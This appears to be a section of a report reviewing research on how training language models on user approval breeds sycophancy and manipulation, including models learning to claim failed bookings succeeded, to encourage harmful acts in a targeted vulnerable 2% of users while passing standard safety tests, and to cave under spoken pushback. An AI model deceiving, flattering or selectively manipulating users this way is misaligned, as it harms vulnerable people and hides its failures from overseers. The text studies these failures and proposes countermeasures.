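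In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by training models on the approval of simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of conversations, training made the approved answers more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the updated model held the next round.

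| Conversation | What users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | support for something harmful they wanted to do | to encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty booking tool | hearing nothing about the error | to say the booking had worked, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | having tried it and enjoyed it | to leave out the drawbacks |
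| Political questions | agreement with their views | to agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had seldom shown most of them.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did, while the rest preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others appropriately. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of the users' characters. The descriptions suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

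Even such a small group is enough, as a short calculation shows. Suppose these 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers earns 1. The average gain is only 0.04, but it amounts to 2 points in each conversation with a vulnerable user, and the other users' feedback doesn't discourage treating the groups differently.

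Average scores can hide this kind of behaviour. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues designed their users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward it. It also used only text. A voice might make targeting easier, because a remark that looks neutral in writing can sound hesitant or lonely, but this is an inference from the text experiment.

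### Warmth and accuracy

People's approval can make a model less accurate even if they never reward a false statement, because they may reward friendliness, and training for friendliness can itself cause errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in this style and compared them with the original versions on questions with verifiable answers.

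| Questions about | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one may start by calling coughing "an interesting response".

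Retraining alone does not explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

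These models learned by imitating warm answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, that the models lost accuracy without any explicit feedback or preference training. The experiment suggests how praise could make models less accurate, but it doesn't show that praise does so, because the models weren't trained on praise. If people speak more kindly to a warm assistant, training on their remarks will make the assistant warmer, and it may then make more errors.

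It is less clear whether training an assistant to have a warm voice has the same effect. Yang and colleagues' version of Kimi-Audio largely kept its abilities on a standard test, but so did most of the warm text models, so this result doesn't rule out the effect.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people react to an assistant that stands by its answers. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. They tested each version on neutral questions and on questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The table shows ratings as differences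 from the accuracy-first version.

| Version | Correct, neutral questions | Correct, after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-first version, which best withstood pressure, as the least respectful and satisfying. Naveed and Fain didn't train a model on these ratings, but doing so could push a model away from that version. It would be less likely to push the model beyond its ordinary behaviour, because people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. Approval may therefore encourage moderate sycophancy more than extreme sycophancy, at least with ordinary users discussing ordinary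 topics.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve emails, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality between versions.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from spoken conversations. People in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Nearly every conversation contained sycophancy, which the researchers defined as excessive efforts to avoid challenging or embarrassing the user. Sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion, but it did affect how people experienced the conversation. If that experience also affects people's remarks, a learner that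 depends on those remarks would be rewarded for sycophancy. Another language model judged the sycophancy from transcripts, so the result applies to the assistant's words and not its voice.

Spoken input can also make a model more likely to give up a correct answer. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions and then challenged their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often three families of models abandoned a correct answer, averaged over mathematical and moral questions.

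| | Written challenge | Spoken challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 14% | 18% |
| Spoken question | 19% | 42% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, the share rose from 4% when everything was written to 21% when everything was spoken. Some of the increase may come from models losing track of a spoken question. With spoken input, the models were also worse at correcting wrong answers after a helpful challenge. But when the user suggested a particular wrong answer, most changes were towards that answer, which fits sycophancy better than confusion.

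Yao and colleagues did not vary the emotion or assertiveness of the voice, so their experiment shows that speaking can increase sycophancy, but not whether an annoyed tone does. They found only a weak tendency for models to give in more often to fast speech.

### Why displeasure is still useful

Complaints often identify real failures. Even after its experience with GPT-4o, OpenAI maintains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Cursor, training on users' responses caused more of the agent's edits to stay in users' code. A system that ignored people's displeasure would miss many mistakes that no automatic test covers, such as putting the cups where their owner can't reach them.

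Deliberate ratings have the same weakness as spontaneous remarks. The ratings OpenAI used were deliberate, and Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which people comparing answers sometimes favoured agreement over truth. Williams and colleagues expect models to be able to exploit paid raters' judgements too. But a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A household robot or personal assistant hears the same person every day and can learn what works on that person.

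If complaints are more reliable than praise, a designer could train the learner only on complaints. This would eliminate positive circuits, because no loop of actions could earn a total reward above zero. But it would also favour a learner that does as little as possible. Cursor's programming agent drifted this way when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

### Countermeasures

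A learner that treats remarks as evidence about the owner's goal has little reason to seek more of them once it is fairly sure of the goal. The best evidence for this approach is Ho and colleagues' dog-training experiment, in which only the programs that treated feedback as a message reliably learned to finish the route.

The method also needs a realistic model of why people praise. When the robot was unsure which shelf its owner wanted the cups on, one "good" raised the probability of the top shelf from 50% to 82%, because she seldom praised the wrong shelf. Suppose the robot apologizes charmingly, and she then says "good" 95% of the time when the shelf is right and 80% when it is wrong. Her "good" should now raise the probability from 50% to only 54%. A program that ignores the effect of the apology will still calculate 82%, which is too confident. A program that accounts for the effect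 can get more information by asking in a neutral voice.

Comparing remarks with the outcome of the task catches some failures. In the booking conversations, the booking system's records would have shown whether a trip had been booked, whatever the user believed. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to filter conversations with harmful answers out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to manipulate people into not making them, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

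Counting only completed bookings would remove the reward for both tactics, but it could teach the assistant to pressure people into keeping trips they should cancel. For matters of taste, such as which shelf the cups go on, the owner's opinion may be the only outcome to check.

Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the models' scores on standard tests, which made the models look safer than they were.

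Waiting before asking for a judgement gives people time to discover a mistake. A traveller who thanks the assistant for a booking will change her mind if she gets to the airport and finds that the booking doesn't exist. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but this was a plan, not a tested result. Late judgements are scarcer and harder to link to a particular answer. A delay also doesn't guarantee a sound judgement. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the simulated users gave feedback after they had acted. Some of them had enjoyed it, so the model learned to make the harmful choice more likely.

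Asking later also differs from training a model to maximize satisfaction over a long period. Williams and colleagues warn that better methods for long-term training could make manipulation more effective. Their attempts at such training, with up to ten steps, did not noticeably increase harmful behaviour, but the training was unstable, so this is little reassurance.

Separate scores for accuracy and manner can stop charm from making up for mistakes, depending on how the designer combines them. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. If the reward is their average, a correct but brusque answer earns 0.5, and so does a wrong but charming one. If the reward is instead

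accuracy × (0.5 + 0.5 × manner)

the brusque answer still earns 0.5, the charming wrong one earns 0, and a correct and charming one earns 1. The accuracy score has to come from something other than the user's reaction, or the two scores will share the same errors.

A voice assistant's test also has to cover situations in which the model is prone to agree with the speaker. Naveed and Fain's four versions differed little on neutral questions, and neutral questions alone would have missed the largest losses from warmth training. The test should therefore include both spoken questions and spoken challenges.

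Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on 5,000 examples of such challenges. Three quarters of the examples taught it to keep a correct answer, and the rest taught it to accept a valid correction. After training, the model abandoned fewer correct answers and accepted more valid corrections. Two other audio models trained on the same examples also abandoned fewer correct answers.
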